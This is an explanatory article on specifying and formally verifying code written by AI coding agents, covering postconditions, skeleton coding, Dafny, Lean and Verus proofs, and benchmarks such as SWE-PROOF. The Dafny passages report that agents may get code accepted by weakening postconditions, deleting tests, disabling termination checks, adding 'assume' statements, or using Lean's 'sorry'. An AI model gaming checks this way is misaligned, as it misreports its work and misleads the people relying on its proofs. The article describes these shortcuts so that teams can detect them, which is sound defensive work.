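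Those figures also depend on the right input arriving. The tests included ones written to trigger each bug, so the experiment shows that the postconditions could detect a failure once it happened. The experiment also used the corrected code to discard bad postconditions, which someone looking for an unknown bug can't do. Only 39% of GPT-4's individual postconditions passed all the tests on the corrected code, even with the better prompt. The rest didn't compile or rejected correct behaviour.

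The same caution applies to the comparison with TOGA, an earlier tool that predicts the expected results of tests. The postconditions caught 59 bugs that TOGA missed, TOGA caught 37 that they missed, and both caught five. But TOGA relied on automatically generated test inputs, which never reached the faulty code for 52 of the 64 bugs the postconditions caught.

The models are old, so the 12.2% is mainly of historical interest. The difference between kinds of postcondition is a more lasting result. On a set of small Python problems, postconditions that only checked the type of the result rejected 27% of wrong programs on average, while those that required part of the result to equal another expression rejected 89%. Type checks were also the most common kind, so a long list of assertions from a model may check very little.

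Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked for faithful contracts, which they call "full". A "partial" postcondition is sound but incomplete. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the condition "the result occurs in the list" is partial, because a program that returns the smallest number also satisfies it. The full version adds that no element is larger than the result.

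None of the 24 tested models wrote correct full contracts for all 40 tasks. The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, and incorrect answers from the proprietary models were often nearly right. Automatically generated tests exposed some wrong contracts that the researchers' own tests had accepted.

### Why the design affects which tests are enough

A behavioural specification, such as the contract for `shared`, defines which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A structural specification defines how the program is divided into types, modules and functions. Many advocates of specification-driven development want people to describe the behaviour and leave the structure to the agent. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skeleton Coding* that leaving the structure to the agent can greatly increase the work of specifying behaviour, because the tests a program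 needs depend on its design.

In the shared-elements task, for example, someone who doesn't know which design the agent chose can't tell whether their tests are sufficient. A program that converts both lists to sets treats long and short lists alike, so a few small tests can cover it well. Another program might use a simple loop for short lists and divide lists of more than 1,000 elements into groups. The same small tests would never run the second method.

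The proposed remedy is a skeleton, which fixes the types, modules and function signatures but leaves the function bodies to the agent. A skeleton for the grouping method might read:

```python
def split(values: list[int], n: int) -> list[list[int]]:
    """Divide values into n groups, numbered from 0.
    Equal values always go into the group with the same number,
    whichever list they come from."""
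    ...
```

def shared_in_group(a: list[int], b: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Return each value that occurs in both groups, once."""
    ...

def shared(a: list[int], b: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Split both lists into equally many groups, compare the groups
    that have the same number, and join the results."""
    ...
```

If the agent's `split` groups values by their position in the list rather than by the values themselves, the whole program will still return the right answer for [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 4], because the shared values happen to be in the same positions. A test of `split` alone can check that 2 is put in the same group wherever it appears.

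Golatkar and colleagues give a larger example, the Python library NumPy. Its rules for selecting parts of an array have many edge cases, and specifying them would take many tests. But most of the rules follow from one structural decision, to represent an array as a view of a block of memory, with a rule for how far to step from one element to the next.

### Ten tests or 1,023

Golatkar and colleagues also prove that the number of tests can differ exponentially between two designs. Their first theorem concerns a program that reads d bits and must return 1 if an odd number are 1, and 0 otherwise. If d is 10, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs.

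In the first design, the program calculates the answer correctly but may contain a special case, one input for which it returns the opposite. There are 1,023 possible programs with a special case (the theorem excludes the input of all zeros) and one without. A test on one input rules out only the program whose special case is that input, so it takes 1,023 tests to be certain of the correct program.

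In the second design, the program combines some or all of the ten bits. There are again 1,024 possible programs, and only the one that uses every bit is correct. Ten tests are enough to identify it, each with one bit set to 1 and the rest to 0. The correct output for every test is 1, but a program that ignores the bit set to 1 returns 0.

| Design | Possible programs | Tests needed | Programs left after the ten tests | Chance that a remaining program is correct |
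|---|---|---|---|---|
| One special case | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,014 | 0.1% |
| Some bits left out | 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 100% |

A person who expects the second design and writes the ideal ten tests for it gets almost no protection if the agent chooses the first. The tests even favour the wrong design. If all 2,048 programs were equally likely at the start, 1,014 of the 1,015 left after the ten tests would have the first design.

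This proof is about an artificial case. Agents don't choose at random among all the programs that pass the tests, and few would write an arbitrary exception for one input in 1,024. The theorem also treats a program as incorrect if it is wrong on just one input, so the 1,013 incorrect programs that remain are all nearly right. A nearly right program may be good enough for recommending films but not for checking passwords. In ordinary software too, the number of passing tests means little without some knowledge of the design.

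### Faults that later steps hide

The second theorem compares tests of a whole program with tests of its parts. The program has n stages in a row. Each stage reads one new bit and one bit from the previous stage, and passes one bit to the next. The correct program always returns 0.

Each wrong program in the proof works like a combination lock, returning 1 for exactly one combination of inputs. Each stage checks its own digit and whether all the earlier digits matched. With n = 20, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A test of the whole program shows only whether the lock opened, so ruling out every such program means testing every combination. Under the theorem's assumptions, accepting a 10% risk of a wrong program reduces this only to about 932,000 tests.

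A single stage has two input bits, so it has only four possible inputs. Testing all 20 stages separately takes 4 × 20 = 80 tests, because a tester can run a stage as if everything had matched so far and see what it does next.

The difference arises because one wrong digit hides what all the later stages would have done. Golatkar and colleagues point out that having many stages doesn't cause the problem by itself. If changing the bit passed to a stage always changed that stage's output, 21 tests of the whole 20-stage program would suffice, fewer than the 80 local ones. Local tests are therefore most valuable where later code can mask an error, for instance by rounding a number or replacing a missing value with a default. They also require the person to know what each part should return, which a user who cares only about the final result may not know.

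Some requirements, such as maintainability, don't show in a program's output. Suppose that one in four programs with the right behaviour is also easy to maintain. Under the paper's model, output tests alone can't raise the chance of getting a maintainable program above 25%, because the other three also pass every test. The person has to include that requirement in the specified program structure or check it another way, such as by limiting the length of functions.

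### Testing seven kinds of specification

To test the idea, Golatkar and colleagues took existing programs, generated specifications from them, and hid the programs. An agent then had to rebuild each program from a task description and one of these specifications, and hidden tests scored the result. The main comparison had seven conditions:

- the task description alone
- individual behaviours in EARS sentences
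- tests of the public functions
- a prose design document
- function stubs, meaning modules and signatures with short descriptions
- stubs with a contract for each function
- stubs with contracts and invariants that span several functions

The second and third describe behaviour, and the last four describe structure. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B.

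| Benchmark | Task description alone | With structure |
|---|---|---|
| SCBench, 35 programming problems | 71.7% | 89.2% |
| SDDBench, 13 Python libraries | 29.0% | 74.2% |
| ProgramBench, 20 programs the agent could run but not read | 64.0% | 73.7% |

The figures are average shares of hidden tests passed. On the first two benchmarks, behavioural specifications added at most 9.4 percentage points. The ProgramBench result is surprising because an agent that can run the original program can in principle learn everything about its behaviour, although it still has to think of the inputs that would reveal its mistakes.

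Luna, the smaller model, gained the most, rising from 21.1% to 79.5% on SDDBench. Its best results came within about 5 to 8 points of Sol's, at a fifteenth of the cost on SCBench and a twenty-sixth on SDDBench. These costs exclude the work of producing the specification, which is the expensive part if a person has to do it.

Structure also improved the code itself. Functions with many branches are hard to maintain. On SDDBench, function signatures reduced the share of a program's complexity in such functions from 0.41 to 0.24, while behavioural specifications raised it to as much as 0.43.

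When the researchers added more contracts to the best skeleton, all correct but overly detailed, pass rates fell, especially for the smaller models. Extra true statements wouldn't hurt a perfect reasoner, but a language model may lose track of the important ones.

### The skeletons came from finished programs

The main objection to these results is that each skeleton came from a program that already worked. It recorded how someone had divided the problem, including which types to use and what each function should receive. A person starting a new project doesn't have that information. The conditions therefore differ in content as well as format, and Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pass rates reflect both the information in each specification and the agent's ability to use it.

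The results for plain stubs strengthen this objection. On SDDBench, stubs without contracts reached 66.4%, which accounts for 37 of the 45 points gained over the task description. Stubs contain the exact names and parameters of the original functions. If the hidden tests called functions that the task description left out, an agent without the stubs would have failed those tests however well it programmed.

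The researchers tried to separate the effect of code-like skeletons from that of prose by adding detail to the prose design documents, up to a sketch of every file. On a subset of the SDDBench libraries, the pass rate rose from 40.1% to 52.8%, still below the best skeleton. But the documents may not have contained the same decisions as the stubs. When Canedo tried to keep the content equal, format made little difference to the strongest model.

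The source of a structure may also explain why Dente and colleagues found the opposite effect when they required a layered architecture. They imposed a standard pattern on every program, whereas each skeleton described a design that had already worked for that program.

One experiment in *Skeleton Coding* avoids the objection because the skeleton came from the agent, not from the hidden source code. Sol repaired programs over eight rounds, learning of new failing tests between rounds. It worked either with the code alone or with a skeleton that it wrote and maintained. By the eighth round, error rates were similar with and without the skeleton, but the agent with a skeleton had run the original program 32% fewer times and written more maintainable code. So a skeleton the agent devises may save effort without making the final program more correct.

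A better study would have programmers write skeletons before any solution exists, record the hours spent, and compare the results with those from spending the same hours on tests. Until someone runs such a study, the case for specifying structure is strongest when the person already knows a good design, as when adding to an existing system. Someone who would be guessing at the structure can ask the agent to propose a skeleton and then review it, or leave the design open.

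### When a model checks the contract

The contracts in these experiments were sentences in the code's documentation, not assertions, so a computer couldn't evaluate them directly. The agent itself or a second model acting as a judge has to decide whether the code meets them. Golatkar and colleagues give a formula for how far to trust a judge's approval. Let α be the share of drafts that are correct and ε the share of wrong drafts that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every correct draft, then

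share of accepted drafts that are correct = α / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Suppose half of all drafts are correct, and the judge accepts all the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 50 correct ones and 15 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted drafts are correct. That may be tolerable for one function, but if a program has ten such functions and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 7%.

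Wrong drafts get through for two reasons. Some break the person's intent but fit the literal wording of the contract, and the judge has no grounds to reject them. Call their share of the wrong drafts β. The judge accepts others by mistake, at a rate e. Together,

ε = β + (1 − β)e.

If the contract requires only that the function "handle repeats sensibly", a program that keeps every repeat arguably complies, even if the person wanted each value once. A better judge can reduce e but can't change β, so ε never falls below β. The 30% in the example could come from β = 20% and e = 12.5%.

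| Change | Wrong drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 77% |
| Perfect judge, same wording | 20% | 83% |
| Precise wording, same judge | 12.5% | 89% |

With these numbers, rewriting the contract helps more than making the judge perfect, though the reverse would be true if the judge caused most of the errors.

Checking each function separately also saves work, provided the checks are exact. If an agent gets each of ten functions right half the time, it needs an average of 1,024 attempts at the whole program to get all ten right at once, but only about 20 attempts at single functions if it can check and retry each one separately.

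An executable assertion replaces the judge, so e falls to zero for every input on which the program runs. But β remains if the assertion checks only part of what is required. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list and the assertion checks only that the result is in the list, it will always accept the smallest number.

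## Writing formal specifications and proving code against them

Unlike an assertion, a proof covers every permitted input before the program runs. But someone has to write the conditions in a formal language, and the agent usually has to supply part of the proof.

### The shared-elements task in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, the running task could look like this:

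```dafny
method Shared(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in result <==> x in a && x in b
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
{
  result := [];
  for n := 0 to |a|
    invariant forall x :: x in result <==> x in a[..n] && x in b
    invariant forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
  {
    assert a[..n+1] == a[..n] + [a[n]];
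    if a[n] in b && a[n] !in result {
      result := result + [a[n]];
    }
  }
  assert a[..|a|] == a;
}
```

The first three lines are the specification. The rest is ordinary code, plus `invariant` and `assert` lines that help the verifier. The notation works as follows:

- `method` begins a function, `returns` names its result, and `seq<int>` is a list of integers that no code can change.
- `ensures` marks a postcondition. A precondition would begin with `requires`.
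- `forall x ::` means "for every x", and `forall i, j ::` means "for every i and j".
- `in` means "occurs in", and `!in` means "does not occur in".
- `&&` means "and". `<==>` means "exactly when", so both sides must be true or both false. `==>` means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true as well.
- `==` means "equals", `!=` "differs from", `<` "is less than" and `<=` "is at most".
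- `|result|` is the number of elements in the result, and `result[i]` is the element at position i, counting from 0.
- `a[..n]` is the first n elements of `a`, `[]` is an empty list, `[a[n]]` is a list with one element, and `+` joins two lists.
- `:=` stores a value. `for n := 0 to |a|` repeats the lines in its braces for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping before |a|, and `if` runs its lines only when the condition is true.

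The first postcondition requires the result to contain exactly the values that occur in both lists. The second requires any two positions in the result to hold different values, so nothing appears twice. No condition specifies the order, so the agent can choose one. There is no `requires` line, so the method has to handle empty lists. The rule against changing the inputs needs no condition, because a `seq` can't change.

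If the first postcondition used `==>` instead of `<==>`, a method that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. The specification GPT-4 wrote for this task has the same flaw.

### Getting the verifier to accept

Dafny turns the code and its conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether such formulas can be true. The solver can't check every possible list length, so it needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. In `Shared`, the invariant is that after n passes the result holds the shared values among the first n elements of `a`. After the last pass, those n elements are the whole list, and the invariant becomes the postcondition. The two `assert` lines help the proof by stating simple facts about lists that the solver can prove but may not use unless they are written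 out.

If an agent forgot the check `a[n] !in result`, Dafny would reject the method and point to the invariant about repeats. Dafny may also reject correct code because the invariant is too weak, a helper is missing, or the solver ran out of time. The agent has to work out the cause. It could also get the program accepted by weakening the postcondition, so the person should protect the specification as they would tests.

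Language models now do most of this work well on short programs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Faria, Trigo and colleagues removed all conditions and hints from 110 Dafny programs and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write new ones from the comments, code and tests. Run in parallel, the two models succeeded on 50.9% of programs at the first attempt and on 57.3% within five separate attempts. When they could use the verifier's error messages to fix their work, they succeeded on 98.2% within eight repairs.

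The tests in these programs checked the specification rather than the code, because when one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's conditions and ignores its body. For example, if a test calls `Shared` on [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] and asserts that 2 is in the result, Dafny can prove the assertion from the version with `<==>` but not from the version with `==>`.

Faria and colleagues also had to tell the models not to bypass checks. A model can delete a test, switch off the check that a loop ends, or add an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. A team that relies on an agent's proofs should use a script to search for these changes.

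Verus brings the same method to Rust, with the conditions written inside the Rust source. Lean works differently. It is a proof assistant, in which the specification is a definition and the claim that the code meets it is a theorem:

```lean
def SharedSpec (a b result : List Int) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b) ∧ result.Nodup

theorem shared_correct (a b : List Int) :
    SharedSpec a b (shared a b) := by
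  -- the agent writes the proof here
```

Here `Prop` marks a statement that is either true or false, and `Nodup` means that a list has no repeats. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "occurs in", ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The agent writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models because the checker rejects any step the model makes up, and the model then tries again. In Lean, the shortcut to search for is the word `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.

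### What acceptance guarantees and what it assumes

If Dafny accepts `Shared`, then for any two lists of integers the method finishes, never reads past the end of a list, and returns a result that meets both postconditions. Not every verifier checks that a program finishes. Nagini, a verifier for Python, does so only if the specification requires it, and otherwise will prove a postcondition for a function that runs forever.

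The guarantee depends on the verifier being correct. Dafny users have to trust its translation into formulas and the solver, both large programs, while Lean users mainly have to trust the kernel.

A proof also depends on assumptions about code it doesn't cover. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) specifies a one-line fix to Django, a framework for building websites, in three formal languages. The fix ensures that after Django deletes a single record from the database, the object in memory loses its ID. It relies on an existing function to remove the row. The Nagini version uses an axiom, a statement the verifier accepts without proof, about what that function does. The version in Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean, treats the number of deleted rows as an input, which needs no axiom but doesn't specify what the deletion does. The Lean proof covers every possible rule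 about which records qualify for this kind of deletion. A wrong axiom can make a proof worthless, so a reviewer should ask for the list of axioms.

The program that runs in production may also differ from the one in the proof. Dafny compiles to languages such as Java and Go, and a fault in the compiler, or in the code that converts a Python list into a `seq`, can introduce bugs that the proof doesn't rule out. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fed random inputs to a compression library with a Lean proof and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, recommends proving properties of the compiled program itself because this removes the need to trust a compiler.

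Some projects publish their assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation describes such a list for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes Lean's kernel, the extraction of the model from the real system, the team's translation of the official processor specification, and less common assumptions such as the consistency of memory.

Code that has been proved to meet its specification can still be wrong if the specification is wrong. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny benchmark to be wrong, and the paper's own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

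### Proofs for 500 real issues

Most research on verified code uses small, self-contained exercises, but Ma and colleagues started from SWE-bench Verified, the 500 bug reports and requests that TDFlow also ran on. Nearly half come from Django. The fixes are small, with a median of four lines added and two removed. For each issue, they had agents write a specification in each of Nagini, Velvet, Lean and EARS, a form of structured English that uses WHEN and SHALL patterns.

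In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's boundaries from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the boundary box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

The agent that wrote a specification could see the issue, the faulty code, the developers' fix and the hidden tests. It also translated the faulty and the corrected code into the verifier's language. A formal specification then had to survive several attacks:

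- The corrected code had to verify, and the faulty code had to fail.
- Small changes to the corrected code, such as a different operator, had to make most versions fail.
- Model "auditors" wrote wrong programs that they hoped would verify, and correct ones that they hoped would not. The final collection includes 16,118 such programs, and the verifier gave the right verdict on all of them.
- A program compared the translated code with the real repository code on 129.8 million inputs and found no disagreement.
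- Auditors ran the real versions of functions covered by axioms, looking for inputs on which an axiom was false.
- Auditors tried to reconstruct the developers' fix from the specification, to make sure it didn't give away the answer.

Specifications that failed were revised, so the perfect scores describe the versions that passed and don't show how often an agent gets a specification right the first time.

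### What a specification added

Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues without seeing the hidden tests. The formal figures below are averages over the three verifiers.

| What the agent had | Passed hidden tests | Also passed a further check | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% | Search for counterexamples |
| Its own formal specification | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof against its own specification |
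| Its own EARS specification | 84.2% | 57.2% | Search for counterexamples |
| A supplied formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof against the supplied specification |
| A supplied EARS specification | 97.8% | 80.0% | Search for counterexamples |

In the search for counterexamples, an auditor wrote new tests that passed with the developers' fix and failed with the agent's. When the agent had been given only the issue, these tests cut the 85.0% pass rate by 26.8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues describe that as about a quarter of the passing patches, but 134 of 425 is closer to a third. Some of these patches may still be correct, because the search uses the developers' fix as the standard and an agent may have made a different, reasonable choice on a point the issue left open.

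Giving agents a correct formal specification raised the share of solutions that passed the hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1%. The specification also identified which functions needed changing. Agents given only those functions' locations reached 88.2%, so the other 6.9 points came from the rest of the specification.

Agents that wrote their own specification did no better for it, scoring between 83.8% and 85.6% depending on the verifier. They could nearly always prove their code against that specification, so difficulty with proofs doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

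### Why structured prose did not close the gap

With a supplied EARS specification, 17.8% of the patches passed the tests but failed the search for counterexamples. With a formal specification, the share of patches that passed the proof was only 0.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the agent could run a check against the specification. An agent with a formal specification can submit its code to the verifier, see which condition fails, and correct it. The EARS document describes the behaviour just as precisely, but the agent can check its code against it only by rereading.

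This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of patches went through different further checks. The formal patches needed a proof, and model judges had to agree that the Python patch matched the proven code. The EARS patches failed if a search found any difference from the developers' fix, including differences that a formal specification might permit. Running that search on the formal patches too would make the comparison fair.

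Ma and colleagues' own figures contradict their further conclusion that structured prose brings none of the improvement that formal specifications do. The supplied EARS documents produced the highest score on the hidden tests and raised the share of patches that survived the search from 58.2% to 80.0%. Both gains must come from the documents' content, since the agent had no verifier to run.

The content also differed between notations. For the Django fix, the Velvet contract takes three lines, while the EARS document has thirteen acceptance criteria. Two of those criteria appear in none of the formal versions, including the requirement that the fix work when a project has renamed its ID field. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that correct decisions help in either notation. A verifier probably helps further, but it is unclear how much.

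### What agents leave out

To see why the agents' own specifications didn't help, Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications from the issue and the repository alone. Three auditors examined each one. On average 56% passed, ranging from 46.0% with Nagini to 61.4% with Lean.

The most common fault, in 42.5% of specifications, was covering too little of the task. Ma and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, a narrower sense of the word than being both sound and complete. If an issue requires changes to two functions and the specification describes one, the verifier accepts a fix that leaves the other broken. Within the functions they did cover, the specifications rejected correct behaviour in 13.1% of cases and accepted faulty code in 3.9%.

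Among unresolved issues, 92.3% of the agents' specifications failed the audit, compared with 50.5% among resolved ones. Bad specifications may cause bad patches, but difficult issues could also lead to both. About half of the successful patches came with a faulty specification, which suggests that the agents often solved the issue without relying on the specification.

The 95.1% is best read as what an almost ideal specification could achieve, because the supplied specifications came from an agent that had seen the solution, which a team with a new problem doesn't have. In one issue, about a function that calculates thresholds, the reporter suggested limiting them to 1, but the developers' fix puts infinity first and the hidden test requires it. The formal specification had to mention infinity, which nobody could have found in the issue. Between 11 and 37 of the 500 specifications, depending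 on the language, disclosed this kind of information.

The proofs also cover translated code, not the Python that runs. Tests and model auditors link the two. For Velvet and Lean, an agent had to write a Python version before the tests could run, and Ma and colleagues regard this as the weakest link. Models judged the agents' specifications, and the main test covered only one model.

### How affordable proof has become

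Until recently, proofs took too much work for most projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Experts spent many person-years on projects of this kind.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in compiled form. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, so they already had small test programs that pass arbitrary data to the library.

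The project turned these test programs into formal specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. People don't have to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them. While doing this, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

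The guarantee covers 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded at run time or faulty hardware.

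"Does not crash" is also nearly the same specification for every program, so nobody had to work out what each library is for. A version of `shared` that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Proving that a program does its job requires a description of that job. The same project had such a description for zlib, a compression library, because a published standard defines its data format. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows that standard.

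Benchmarks show a similar contrast between proving and specifying. Vericoding, a benchmark in several verification languages, tests whether models can write code that a verifier accepts. Ma and colleagues cite research reporting that agents now solve nearly every task in existing Lean benchmarks of this general kind. They also cite a benchmark for writing specifications of whole repositories, where the best model succeeded on 20.2% of tasks.

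Formalising a program can be useful even without a complete specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of Anthropic's software libraries. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, agree that the bugs were real but note that finding them doesn't prove the rest of the code correct.

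### Requirements that resist formal statement

Ma and colleagues also tried their method on 266 larger tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For 22 of them, no specification in any of the three formal languages could distinguish the old code from the new. Sixteen of these tasks only moved or renamed code. For example, the developers of a web browser renamed the command `buffer` to `tab_select`. The program computes the same values under either name, so conditions on those values can't distinguish the two versions, but a simple test can check whether the new name exists.

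Neither a test nor a proof can establish that `tab_select` is the better name, because that depends on what users expect. Nor can they establish that a screen is easy to use, that a design looks good, or that a colleague will find the code readable. A team can set measurable limits instead, such as no function longer than 40 lines or no task that takes more than three clicks. These limits are easy to check, but an agent can meet the first by cutting a clear function into several obscure ones. It is more useful to give the agent examples of code or screens the team likes and have a person look at the result.

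## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant

A verifier can prove that code meets a formal specification, but not that the specification describes what somebody wanted. People and tools can look for mismatches by running the specification on known cases, translating it back into English, or auditing it.

### How an empty list gets through

Human reviewers rated GPT-4's specification for the shared-elements task strong, although an empty list always satisfies it. Written in the same notation as the `Shared` method, its first condition was:

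```dafny
  ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
```

An empty result contains no values, so it can't break this condition or the ban on repeats. Replacing "implies" (`==>`) with "if and only if" (`<==>`) fixes the specification, because the result must then contain every shared value.

Lahiri exposed the fault by replacing the method's code with a fixed answer, so that Dafny tests the specification rather than a program. In simplified form:

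```dafny
{
  assume {:axiom} a == [3, 4, 5, 6] && b == [5, 7, 4, 10];
  assert a[1] == 4 && b[2] == 4;
  result := [4];
}
```

The `assume` line fixes the inputs, and the `assert` line is a hint for the solver. The right answer is 4 and 5 in either order, so a good specification should make verification fail here.

| Fixed answer | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accepts | accepts |
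| [5, 4] | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |

Lahiri's script creates up to five wrong answers per test. For lists, it drops an element or inserts a random one. He ran it on 64 specifications. The results mostly agreed with the human ratings, but at least two more "strong" specifications turned out to be too loose. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a program could return a million for [1, 5].

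### Why a verifier cannot find the fault alone

Dafny receives the code and its conditions but not the English request, so it cannot detect a missing condition. It accepted GPT-4's own program because the program met the faulty specification. Weak conditions also make proofs easier, so a specification that is too loose is less likely to attract attention than one that is too strict, which makes correct code fail to verify.

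A person can still use the verifier to search for conditions that are too loose, by asking an agent for the most trivial program that passes. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, AlphaVerus, that searches for such programs automatically. In the shared-elements example, it might find a program that always returns an empty list. Something outside the proof must then show that this answer is wrong.

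### Running the specification on good and bad cases

Lahiri's method needs cases with known answers, and programming contests can supply many of them. Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, from 581 tasks on the contest site Codeforces. In each task, an agent reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and postcondition in Verus. The test environment, Verus-SpecGym, then checks them against four groups of cases.

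One of the paper's examples is a function that returns the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. For each group, the table gives one case and a faulty condition that the case exposes.

| Case | Correct verdict | Faulty condition |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | accept | Requires each number to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input: [3, 2, 3] | reject | Checks only the length of the list |
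| Right output: −1 for k = 24 in the first list | accept | Allows only positions inside the list |
| Wrong output: 3 for k = 20 in the first list | reject | Allows any position that holds k |

A postcondition that rejects too much makes the specification too strict, whereas a precondition that rejects too much makes it too loose, because the proof no longer covers the excluded inputs. A precondition that accepts too much can make a correct program fail to verify, as when the program relies on sorted input but the precondition allows unsorted lists.

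A computer can't always run a logical formula directly, since "for every x" may cover infinitely many values. Verus-SpecGym first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a given case. If Verus can prove neither, Verus-SpecGym converts the formula into an ordinary Rust function that tries every value within a limited range.

The cases come from Codeforces' official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break other people's programs that have already passed those tests. A hack that the site rules invalid becomes an example of an invalid input. A valid hack supplies an input and the attacked program's output, which the site has judged right or wrong. On average, a task has 158 cases that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject. The agent sees three of the cases that the specification should accept and none of those it should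 reject.

| Model | Tasks with all good cases accepted | Tasks with every case judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate falls by 19 points when the bad cases are counted as well as the good ones, so a check with only good cases would have passed many loose specifications. The model could often solve problems that it had specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 such problems, and it solved 153 of them in Python. The open models often wrote specifications that didn't compile, so their scores partly reflect trouble with Verus. Each agent had only 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, and newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

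The researchers also tested whether a model could find the faults by reading. They gave GPT-5.3-Codex 191 of its own specifications that compiled but failed at least one case, and it approved 49 (26%). It was reviewing its own work, so it may have repeated the misreading that caused the fault. Even so, the result is a good reason to run cases rather than rely on a model's review.

### Translating the formula back into English

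A reader who has just seen the request "sort a list" expects the formula to describe sorting and may overlook what it leaves out. Amster and colleagues designed their tool, claimcheck, to avoid this bias. It works in two steps:

1. One model reads the formula without seeing the request, and describes in plain English what the formula guarantees.
2. Another model compares that description with the request, without seeing the formula, and decides whether they mean the same thing.

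In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`, but the contract is `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`. The first model's output describes `c` as containing every element except the last, and the second model flags that the method removes the wrong end. For GPT-4's shared-elements specification, a blind description might read, "Every value in the result occurs in both lists, and no value appears twice," which doesn't require the result to include all the shared values.

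Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, of which 1,380 were mismatched. More than half of the matching pairs contained harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. Only 362 pairs were Dafny contracts. The others were mathematics competition problems in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

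The table compares claimcheck with a single model call that received the request and the formula together, along with the same advice about harmless rewrites. A false alarm occurs when the judge rejects a faithful statement. Some of the rates are calculated from averages in the paper.

| Language | Faults detected, single call | Faults detected, claimcheck | False alarms, single call | False alarms, claimcheck |
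|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 92.3% | 94.5% | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Lean | 95.9% | 88.4% | 29.5% | 12.6% |
| Rocq | 99.5% | 98.2% | 33.5% | 22.2% |

On Isabelle, the average of the detection rate and the share of faithful statements accepted rose from 85.3% to 91.3%. Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck missed nearly three times as many faults as the single call, so a team mainly worried about missed faults might prefer the single call there.

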